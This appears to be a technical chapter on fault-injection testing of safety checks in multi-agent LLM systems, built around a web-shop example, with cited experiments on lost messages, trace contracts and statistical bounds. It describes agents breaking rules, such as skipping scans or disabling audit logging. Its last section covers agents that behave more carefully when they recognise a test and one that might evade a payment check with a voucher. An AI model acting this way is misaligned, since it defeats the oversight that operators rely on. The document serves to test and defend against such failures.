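The measured loss rates may depend on whether the agent that receives an error is also the one that acts. In the web shop, the checker receives the scanner's error, but the worker deploys the code. The worker may get only a weakened message, such as "the scan is still outstanding", or no message at all, which could make the loss rate higher than for a single agent. The rate could also be lower, because the worker might refuse to deploy without the checker's approval. Ma and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

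The result for clearer error messages also applies only to agents that received the message directly. In a team, a precise status might help more because it has to stay intact when one agent passes it to another, or it might make no difference because the next agent ignores it too.

The gate might also send guidance to the wrong agent. If the gate sends the worker an instruction to run a second scanner, but only the checker has access to one, the worker has to pass the request on. Plans would probably also expire more often, because ARGUS ties each plan to the state it was tested in, and other agents may change that state before the plan runs.

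Claude Code is a partial example of a gate for several agents. A main agent can hand work to subagents, whose actions go through the same review as its own. The classifier also reviews each subagent's final report. If the classifier is unavailable then, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is less risky than allowing an unreviewed action, because a report changes nothing by itself. But the 68 runs that continued despite a negative verification are a reason not to rely on the note alone.

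Claude Code also treats an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block a deployment. The classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear if Claude Code removes that message when shortening the conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores outside the conversation.

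## How withheld or delayed messages change unsafe actions

Zhou and colleagues found that a team of agents is usually less likely to finish its task after losing a message. The loss doesn't always make the team more dangerous, though. If the planner in the web shop tells the worker to release version 2.4 without waiting for an approval, losing that message may keep an unscanned version offline. But if the worker misses a message on how to get a scan, it may release version 2.4 without one.

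Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tested both cases by giving agents the same decision with and without a teammate's message.

### One decision under three conditions

The four-agent teams consist of two specialists, a coordinator and an executor. The first three do their work once, and the software saves the coordinator's message to the executor. The executor then makes its decision under three conditions: with the real message, with a *placebo* (a neutral message in the same format) or with no message, which Zhu calls hidden delivery. Its model, tools and permissions stay the same. If the whole team started again for each condition, the coordinator might write a different message, and nobody could tell whether the new message or the delivery condition had changed the executor's action.

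The executor chooses one of three options: complete the required check and then do the task, do the task without the check, or do nothing. It can't see the result of the check or choose again. The software carries out the chosen option in a benign case and a risky case, which differ in one fact. In the web shop, version 2.4 would already be approved in the benign case but not in the risky one.

A *violation* is an action that breaks a policy rule in the risky version, such as bypassing an approval or passing on protected information. *Safe completion* means finishing the task in the risky version without breaking a rule, and *benign success* means finishing it in the benign version. Ordinary code determines all three from the recorded events and the final state.

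There are two types of task. In *optional* tasks, the executor can choose the safe option without any message. In *required-route* tasks, the safe option depends on information that the executor can look up only with the instructions in the real message.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next 80B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. Each did 48 optional tasks five times, for a total of 960 comparisons per team size, and 12 required-route tasks five times, for a total of 240.

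### Why the test needs a placebo

The table shows the results for the optional tasks. The two-agent teams had only a planner and an executor.

| Team | Measure | Real message | Placebo | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents | Violations | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Four agents | Benign success | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Two agents | Violations | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Two agents | Benign success | 97.1% | 66.7% | 56.9% |

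In four-agent teams, the real message raised violations by 20.3 percentage points compared with hidden delivery, but by 16.4 points compared with the placebo, which contained no advice. The other four points or so came from receiving any message. Without the placebo, a tester would attribute the whole increase to what the coordinator wrote. The placebo also raised benign success by 10 points.

Irrelevant text had larger effects in other experiments. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small models play repeated two-player games and estimated how likely each was to change its move from one round to the next. With Falcon 3 7B, a real message from the partner lowered this probability by 4.40 points, and unrelated dummy text lowered it by 4.82. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the dummy text lowered it by 7.39 points, but the same text raised it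 by 8.19 when it looked like a message from the partner. A placebo therefore needs the same format as the real message. It can also have effects of its own, so the hidden condition is still useful.

In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' answers to questions with and without a helper's message. Always choosing the correct answer when either version produced it would make the messages look very valuable, but much of that apparent value came from giving the agent another chance to answer differently. Inputs with no relevant content, such as a message written for another question, reproduced a median of 76% of the gain when they changed answers as often as the helper's messages did.

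### Good advice and bad advice

In a follow-up, Zhu sorted 959 saved messages from four-agent teams by what the coordinator had recommended. All but 27 clearly recommended either completing the check first or acting directly.

| Coordinator's advice | Violations with the real message | Violations with neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the check first | 0 of 713 | 39 of 713 |
| Act directly | 218 of 219 | 21 of 219 |

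The average increase in violations combines two opposite effects. Replacing good advice with neutral text caused some violations, while replacing bad advice prevented most of the violations in those cases. The follow-up was exploratory, because Zhu designed it after seeing earlier results. Because the coordinators chose what to recommend, the good-advice and bad-advice groups may contain different tasks, but that probably doesn't explain such a large contrast.

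The effect of losing a message also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting directly. Its real messages raised safe completion by 41.3 points compared with neutral text and left violations unchanged. Qwen3 Next recommended acting directly in 78 of 240 cases, and its real messages raised violations by 31.7 points and lowered safe completion by 10.4. Losing a message would therefore mostly reduce safe completion for a Claude team but make a Qwen team safer on average. Each model both wrote and received the messages, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen3 Next gives worse advice or follows bad advice more readily.

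A single agent that went through each task in four passes had a violation rate of 0.7% and a benign success rate of 93.2%, almost as high as that of the four-agent teams. But it had access to more of the information than the executor did, so the comparison doesn't prove that splitting the work caused the violations.

### Messages that the safe option depends on

In the required-route tasks, safe completion rose from 14.6% with hidden delivery to 88.7% with the real message, a gain of 74.2 points. The gain over the placebo was 66.7 points. Violations fell from 10.0% to none. When the message gave the wrong route, only one of 240 runs ended in safe completion.

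The gain in safe completion was almost inevitable, because Zhu built these tasks so that the executor needed the message. The drop in violations is more informative, because an executor without the route could always avoid a violation by doing nothing. It usually did avoid one, but in one run in ten it took an unsafe action. That rate is uncertain because there were only 12 tasks.

A message can also arrive with its safety requirement weakened. In one experiment from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, agents took a forbidden action in 85.2% of cases after such a handoff and in none after the researchers restored the full requirement. Adding an instruction to check authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the requirement remained inactive in 95.3% of the handoffs, which a tester who looked only at the actions would have missed.

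### Four outcomes instead of one success rate

A run can be safe or unsafe, and it can finish the task or leave it unfinished. In the web shop, the four outcomes are:

| | Finished | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Version 2.4 goes live with a scan and an approval | Version 2.3 stays live |
| Unsafe | Version 2.4 goes live without a scan | The worker puts part of 2.4 live without a scan, then crashes |

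The 959 runs in the follow-up with optional tasks can be sorted the same way, assuming that direct action finishes the task in the risky version as it does in the benign one.

| Outcome | Real message | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and finished | 702 | 606 |
| Safe but unfinished | 39 | 293 |
| Unsafe but finished | 218 | 60 |
| Unsafe and unfinished | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the real message with neutral text lowers the share of finished tasks from 95.9% to 69.4%, so losing the message looks harmful if a tester counts only completion. It also raises the share of runs without a violation from 77.3% to 93.7%, so the loss looks beneficial if the tester counts only safety. The share of runs that are both safe and finished falls from 73.2% to 63.2%. This is the best single measure of useful work, but it doesn't show that violations were more than three times as common with the real message.

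The last row is empty because each executor took only one action. An agent that works through many steps could break a rule and then fail to finish. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies, sorts runs into successful, safe but incomplete, and unsafe. These categories are enough to measure safety, but splitting the unsafe runs into complete and incomplete also shows how many violations an ordinary completion test would count as successes. Most of the runs in which Ma and colleagues saw agents lose protection after a tool outage are violations of this kind.

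A large share of reported successes can be unsafe. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed three models' successful runs on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, and found violations in 27% to 78% of them. They used a language model to judge the runs. They also defined violations more broadly than Zhu, counting cases where the model told a customer something untrue.

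A high safety score can be misleading too. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents complied with the safety checks in an average of 91.2% of the tasks that had them, but completed only 66.8% of those tasks correctly. The model with the highest compliance rate, Nemotron Super 3 120B, ranked 14th overall.

### Masking, delay and warnings

In the same follow-up, Zhu changed how the coordinator's message reached the executor.

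| What the executor received | Violations |
|---|---|
| The original message | 22.7% |
| The original message with a different sender label | 22.2% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 6.3% |
| A masked message | 4.2% |
| The original message, but only after the executor had chosen | 1.7% |

Delay appears to work best, but the delayed message arrived too late to affect the executor's only decision, so it was equivalent to a lost message. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent waits for a late message or receives it halfway through a longer task. Delaying a message that withdraws a permission can also do harm, since such notices helped agents follow authorisation rules in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*.

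Masking prevented 209 of the 218 original violations (95.9%), but 31 previously safe runs became unsafe, so the net reduction was 178. A tester who repeats only the unsafe runs will miss these new violations. Some may be due to chance, because 14 of 192 executors also changed their action when Zhu repeated the same prompt.

Zhu also tested two instructions that left the message in place:

| Instruction to the executor | Change in violations | Change in benign success |
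|---|---|---|
| Treat recommendations as evidence, not as authority | −9.4 points | −17.7 points |
| Check the prerequisites before choosing | −8.9 points | −8.9 points |

The second instruction looks considerably better than the first. In the optional tasks, an executor that acts directly succeeds in the benign version and commits a violation in the risky one, while an executor that checks first succeeds safely in both. The benign success rate therefore equals the violation rate plus the safe completion rate. By this calculation, the first instruction reduced safe completion by about 8.3 points and the second left it unchanged. However, the second instruction made some executors do nothing in cases where acting directly would have been allowed. Many violations remained under both instructions.

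### When only some messages get lost

A faulty connection may affect messages with good and bad advice alike. Suppose a third of a team's tasks are optional and two thirds are required-route tasks, with the violation rates that Zhu measured. If every message arrives, the overall violation rate is

1/3 × 21.4% + 2/3 × 0% ≈ 7.1%.

If every message gets lost, it is

1/3 × 1.0% + 2/3 × 10.0% = 7.0%.

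If the losses are random, the overall violation rate stays at about 7% however many messages disappear, because the optional tasks would become much safer and the required-route tasks more dangerous. Safe completion in the required-route tasks would fall from 88.7% to 14.6%. A tester who recorded only overall violations would conclude that message loss doesn't affect safety, so the test has to record violations and safe completion separately for each type of task. The mix of tasks in this example is invented, and real systems may have a very different one.

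Losing one message may also have no visible effect because another agent has said the same thing. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, measures this with h(S), the model's support for a forbidden action, expressed as log-odds, when it sees the set of messages S. If M is the full set, the necessity and sufficiency of message i are

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i), and sufficiency = h({i}) − h(∅).

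Suppose two agents each tell the worker that version 2.4 doesn't need a scan. Either message alone is enough to persuade the worker, so the worker skips the scan unless both get lost.

In a simulated deployment task, agents sometimes broke the rules by switching off audit logging. Chidichimo analysed 485 of these decisions and found that 61% depended on redundant messages of this kind. Removing a selected group of messages reduced the violation rate from 98% to 9% overall. In the redundant cases, the rate was still 93% after removing only the most necessary message.

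A network fault drops messages regardless of whether they are harmful. In a separate set of constructed conversations, removing selected messages reduced violations from 93% to 6%, but removing the same number at random reduced them only to 88%. Removing selected messages can also interfere with correct decisions. In recorded games of Among Us, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, removing the messages and other information behind correct votes reduced votes against the same impostor from 92% to 54%.

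A tester has to drop every copy of redundant advice at once to see its effect, as in the earlier example of the ratings service and its cache.

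## Building a fault-injection test of a safety check

Suppose the web shop also has three agents that handle refunds. An intake agent writes each customer's claim into a case record that all three share. A checker reviews the case, and a payment agent asks a payment service to send the money. The shop requires approval of the current version of the case before the agents may pay a refund above 500 euros.

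To test whether this rule holds when faults occur, the shop needs a log of each run, a version of the rule that a program can check against the log, and a way to cause the faults.

### Recording clean and faulted runs

The tool llmmas-otel can provide the log and some of the faults. A developer marks the places where agents exchange messages or make calls and leaves the rest of the system's code alone. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* lists the faults that the tool can cause at three injection points:

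| Injection point | Faults |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | Delay, loss, shortened content |
| Tool calls | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed reply |
| Calls to the language model | Delay, timeout, network error, refusal because of too many requests, malformed reply |

The tool records a run as a trace of *spans*, one for each operation. A run contains phases, a phase contains agents' steps, and a step contains messages and calls. If the tester delays the checker's approval, the faulted trace still has a span for that message in the same place as in the clean trace, but with extra labels for the type of fault and the setting that triggered it. The tester can then compare the two traces and look for the first difference after the fault.

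llmmas-otel doesn't yet make that comparison automatically, and it takes some work by hand because two runs of the same task differ even without a fault. The tool stores a digest of each message, for example, but the digest changes if the checker words its approval slightly differently.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers a partial solution. It saves every tool reply from a clean run, then runs the agent again with the same replies except for one. If the agent makes a call that wasn't in the clean run, AgentCheck sends it to the real tool. It then marks the first step where the two runs differ. AgentCheck covers the connection between an agent and its tools, so the refund test would also need something similar for messages between agents.

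llmmas-otel also can't inject faults into memory yet, such as an outdated case record, and its list of faults doesn't include duplicate requests. A developer can add new faults without changing the agents' code.

The tool's developers have tested it only with delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition and added a one-second delay to either a model call or a message. In a simple system with two agents, a delayed message made the run an average of 1.3 seconds longer. In ChatDev, where several agents discuss a program at length, it made the run an average of 59 seconds longer. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have raised the average. The length of ChatDev's discussions probably varies even without a delay, so some of the extra time may not come from the delay. Comparing runs without a delay would show how large this variation is.

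### The rule as a condition on the log

*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) defines a *contract* as a rule that a program can check against a log. A step contract applies to a single entry, and a trace contract applies to the whole log or to the log up to a certain point. When a run breaks a contract, the program can identify the first step that broke it and the agent that took that step. The framework counts broken contracts separately from unfinished tasks. It is still a proposal, and Paduraru and colleagues have not reported results from a running system.

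One of their contract templates, "verify before acting", requires a verification within the last *h* steps before any action with outside effects. This doesn't fit the refund rule. With *h* = 10, the program would accept an approval from five steps ago even if somebody had edited the case since, and it would reject a valid approval from 20 steps ago. To enforce the refund rule, the program has to compare version numbers instead of counting steps.

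The log needs three kinds of event:

- *edit(c, v)*: the case database stores version *v* of case *c*.
- *approval(c, v, b)*: an approval of version *v*, for up to *b* euros, reaches the payment agent.
- *payment(c, a)*: the payment service sends *a* euros for case *c*.

The software around the agents has to write the log entries, because an agent might report an approval it never received. The log records an approval when it arrives, not when the checker sends it. Otherwise, a payment would look approved even if the approval had been lost on the way.

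A rule that only requires every payment above 500 euros to follow an approval of the current version is too weak. The payment agent could still pay 800 euros twice on one approval, split 800 euros into two payments of 400, or pay 900 euros when the checker had approved 800.

Using the total for each case closes these gaps. For any payment on case *c*, let *V* be the version that is current at that moment, and let *S* be the total paid on the case so far, including this payment. The payment is allowed if

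*S* ≤ 500, or the log already contains *approval(c, V, b)* with *b* ≥ *S*.

A run violates the rule if any payment fails this test. If the service pays 800 euros twice, *S* is 1,600 after the second payment, which is more than the approved 800.

The test depends on the order of events. If the case database and the payment service have separate clocks, the log may show an edit and a payment in the wrong order. To prevent this, both should number their entries from the same counter.

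### Five faults and their expected results

In each test, a customer claims 800 euros and the checker approves version 3 of the case. In a clean run, the service pays the 800 euros once. In two of the tests, the customer also asks for the money to go to a different bank account. This edit creates version 4, which needs a new approval because the request might come from a fraudster.

| Fault | Injection point | Expected result |
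|---|---|---|
| Approval lost | Message from the checker to the payment agent | The service pays nothing until the payment agent has asked for the approval again and received it |
| Approval delayed past an edit | The same message | The approval is for version 3, so the service refuses to pay until the checker approves version 4 |
| Duplicate payment request | Call to the payment service | The service pays 800 euros once and answers the repeat with the stored result |
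| Checker unreachable | All messages to the checker | The service doesn't pay, and the payment agent hands the case to a person. Refunds of up to 500 euros still go through |
| Outdated case record | The payment agent's read of the record | The agent sees version 3 and requests the payment. The service looks up the case itself, finds version 4 and refuses |

The timing of the edit depends on the fault. For the delayed approval, the edit comes ten minutes after the checker sends its approval, by which time the payment agent has already paid in a clean run. A fixed delay might end before the edit, so the tester should hold the approval until the log shows version 4. For the outdated record, the edit comes before the payment agent opens the case, so a clean run needs a second approval.

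*When Agentic Executions Fail* specifies each fault by where it occurs, which call triggers it and what it changes. It also requires the fault to make a real difference, since an "outdated" record that matches the current one would test nothing. The tester also has to decide how long each fault lasts, which is a separate setting in the testbed in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). Making the checker unreachable for one call tests whether the payment agent tries again, while making it unreachable for the whole run tests whether the system fails closed. As in any fault-injection test, a run counts only if the fault appears in the log.

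The outdated record can test either the payment agent or the payment service. He et al. accept a fault as a test of an agent only if the agent could have discovered the truth by normal means before relying on the false information. The payment agent could do so if it were able to request the latest version number. If every read returned version 3, the agent could not discover that the record was outdated, and the test would show only whether the service stops the payment.

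The shop should write down the expected results before the first run, or it may be tempted to explain away a bad outcome. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* similarly advises customers to define which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It recommends running such tests at least once a month, outside live operation.

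A companion page, AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, includes lost messages, duplicate deliveries and delayed approvals among the failures to test. It says that companies most often overlook disruptions such as delayed approvals, because every component still responds. It also recommends adding a test after each real incident and blocking new releases that fail the tests. The advice is sensible, but AWS offers no data showing that these practices work, and it sells some of the testing services it recommends.

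### Making sure the check does something

If the payment agent always waits for an approval, the payment service never has to refuse anything. The test would then find no violations even if the service's check were broken.

The shop can test the service directly by replacing the payment agent's language model with a *mock*, a program that returns prepared replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The mock requests 800 euros without an approval, and the test software checks the trace to confirm that the service refused. The test is fast and repeatable, and the shop doesn't have to pay for a language model. The tester can also easily reach the moment just after an edit by scripting the beginning of a run and then switching to the real model. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and AWS, report that the method helped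 in their own projects, but they have not measured the benefit.

The shop should also repeat the full test with the service's check switched off and no real money involved. If the agents make unapproved payments in 20 of 60 runs with the check off and in none with it on, the check evidently makes a difference. If they make none either way, the faults were too mild to test the check.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this idea as a formula. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a run reveals a violation if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability if the system is acceptably safe. Each run without a violation multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

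(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a single run cuts the odds to a ninth of their previous value. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are equal, the factor is 1, so no number of runs provides any evidence.

### What 300 runs without a violation prove

Suppose the shop runs each of the five faults 60 times and finds no violations in the 300 runs. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If each run has a probability *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

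(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If *n* independent trials produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n* for large *n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Any higher rate would have produced at least one violation more than 95% of the time.

| Runs, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
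| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kaur calculates that 299 runs are enough for a bound of 1% and traces the method to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) recommends the method for fault-injection tests of agents that manage computer networks. In its pilot study, no agent damaged another customer's service when faults were injected, but each type of interface had only four runs, which is too few to rule out a high rate of damage. Even if agents caused damage half the time, four runs would all be free of damage once in 16 tries.

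The 1% bound for the refund system applies to the five faults combined in equal shares. If the system violated the rule in nearly 5% of runs with an outdated record and never with the other faults, the average would still be below 1%. For each fault separately, the shop can claim only the 4.9% bound from 60 runs. If it wants to be 95% confident that all five bounds hold at once, each bound rises to about 7.4%. A 1% bound for every fault would take 299 runs per fault, or 1,495 in total.

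If a violation occurs, the shop should find the cause instead of calculating a new percentage, because a correct check in the payment service should never let an unapproved refund through. After the repair, the count has to restart from zero because the earlier runs tested different software.

### Sixty cases or six

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not if the tester keeps reusing the same few refund cases. An agent will often get the same case right every time or wrong every time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks in every run, solved 10 in every run, and had mixed results on only 35.

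*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. A value of 1 means repeating a task always gives the same result, and 0 means the choice of task makes no difference. For the coding agent, the reported figures imply a value of about 0.66.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts repeated runs into an equivalent number of independent ones. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs per case and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective number is

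*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose the shop tests a fault with six refund cases and runs each case ten times. With ρ = 0.66, the 60 runs are equivalent to about 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.66) ≈ 8.6 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 29%. If every repetition of a case gave the same result, the 60 runs would be equivalent to only six, and the upper bound would be 39%. These figures are rough because violations of a payment rule may vary more or less between cases than success at coding tasks does.

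Repeated runs can reveal mistakes that an agent makes only occasionally, and an exact repetition can help confirm a repair. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their scenarios with the same saved tool replies and got the same verdict every time. Their tool is therefore good at reproducing a known problem, but the reruns don't show how an agent would handle other cases.

The shop should therefore use 60 different cases for each fault, and preferably 300 different cases overall, with a clean run of each for comparison. It should draw them at random from past claims above 500 euros, because the bound applies only to the kind of case in the sample. Sixty simple claims would reveal little about disputed ones. The test report should state the number of cases and how the shop chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported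 rate of 0% may be rounded, so without the number of trials it doesn't even establish that nothing went wrong.

### Whether the faults are realistic

Injected faults may look different from real ones, so the test's results may not carry over to real operation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an unrealistic test environment can distort results. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply, to predict how often the model would misbehave after its release. Most predictions for a series of models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but for one kind of misbehavior they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated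 environment and the real one.

A fault-injection test estimates how often the system breaks the rule when a fault occurs. The shop can get the frequency of faults from its incident records. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds above 500 euros a year and 1% of them encounter one of the five faults. If the system violates the rule in at most 1% of those cases, the faults cause at most about one unapproved payment a year. This calculation assumes that the five faults are about equally common. It excludes violations that occur without any fault, which were common in the experiments by Ma and colleagues, so the shop also has to count violations in the clean runs.

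The tester can also make the faults more realistic. Bracciale and colleagues disturb the network that the agent's tools rely on, for example by dropping packets or freezing a machine, so the tools produce their own error messages. In the refund test, the tester could disconnect the checker's server instead of sending the payment agent an invented timeout message.

None of this helps with faults nobody has thought of. Incident records don't fully solve that problem, because silent failures may never appear in them.

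### Combinations of faults

Real outages often cause several faults at once, so testing one fault at a time can miss failures that occur only when two faults combine. Mazumder and Lia acknowledge that their work has this limit. Five faults form ten pairs, which would take another 600 runs at 60 runs per pair. Testing all 26 combinations of two or more faults would take 1,560 runs, and varying the order or timing of the faults would add more.

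A better approach is lineage-driven fault injection, described earlier with the ratings service and its cache. In the test with the outdated record, the payment service prevented the violation by looking up the current version, so the next test makes that lookup return version 3 as well. The service then accepts the old approval and sends 800 euros to the wrong account. Both faults could occur together if the agent and the service read from the same outdated copy of the database.

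Paduraru and colleagues propose automating the search. They score each fault by how intrusive it is, and a program looks for the set of faults with the lowest total score that breaks a contract. If the program finds one, the shop has a concrete bug to fix. If it finds none, the shop can't use that result to calculate an upper bound like the ones above, because the program chose the combinations deliberately rather than sampling them at random.

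The shop could use a stronger method for the payment service by running a model checker, like the one Khan used to study stale generation, on a simplified model of the service with a fixed number of edits, approvals and payments. This could show that the design is sound, at least within that limit. No comparable method exists for the agents, because nobody can list everything a language model might write.

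### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may behave more carefully when its input looks like a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Of the runs in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, 24% were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other runs. The model may have been more suspicious in tasks where the danger was obvious, so the suspicion may not have caused the difference. But if it did, the refund test would make the agents look safer than they are.

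Searching the agents' reasoning for remarks about being tested is not enough to tell whether they have recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines models that recognise tests and behave differently in them without saying so.

More realistic inputs should make a test harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in normal use, and far less often than in conventional tests. The shop could use copies of real refund cases with the personal details changed. It would still need a simulated payment service so that no money moves, and Williams and colleagues found realistic simulated tools the hardest to build.

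The objection doesn't apply to the payment service's check, which is ordinary code that compares version numbers and amounts and works the same way whether or not the model notices a test. The objection still has no complete answer for the choices left to the agent. For example, during an outage the payment agent might get around the check by sending the customer an 800-euro voucher, and it might do so only when nothing about the case looks like a test.
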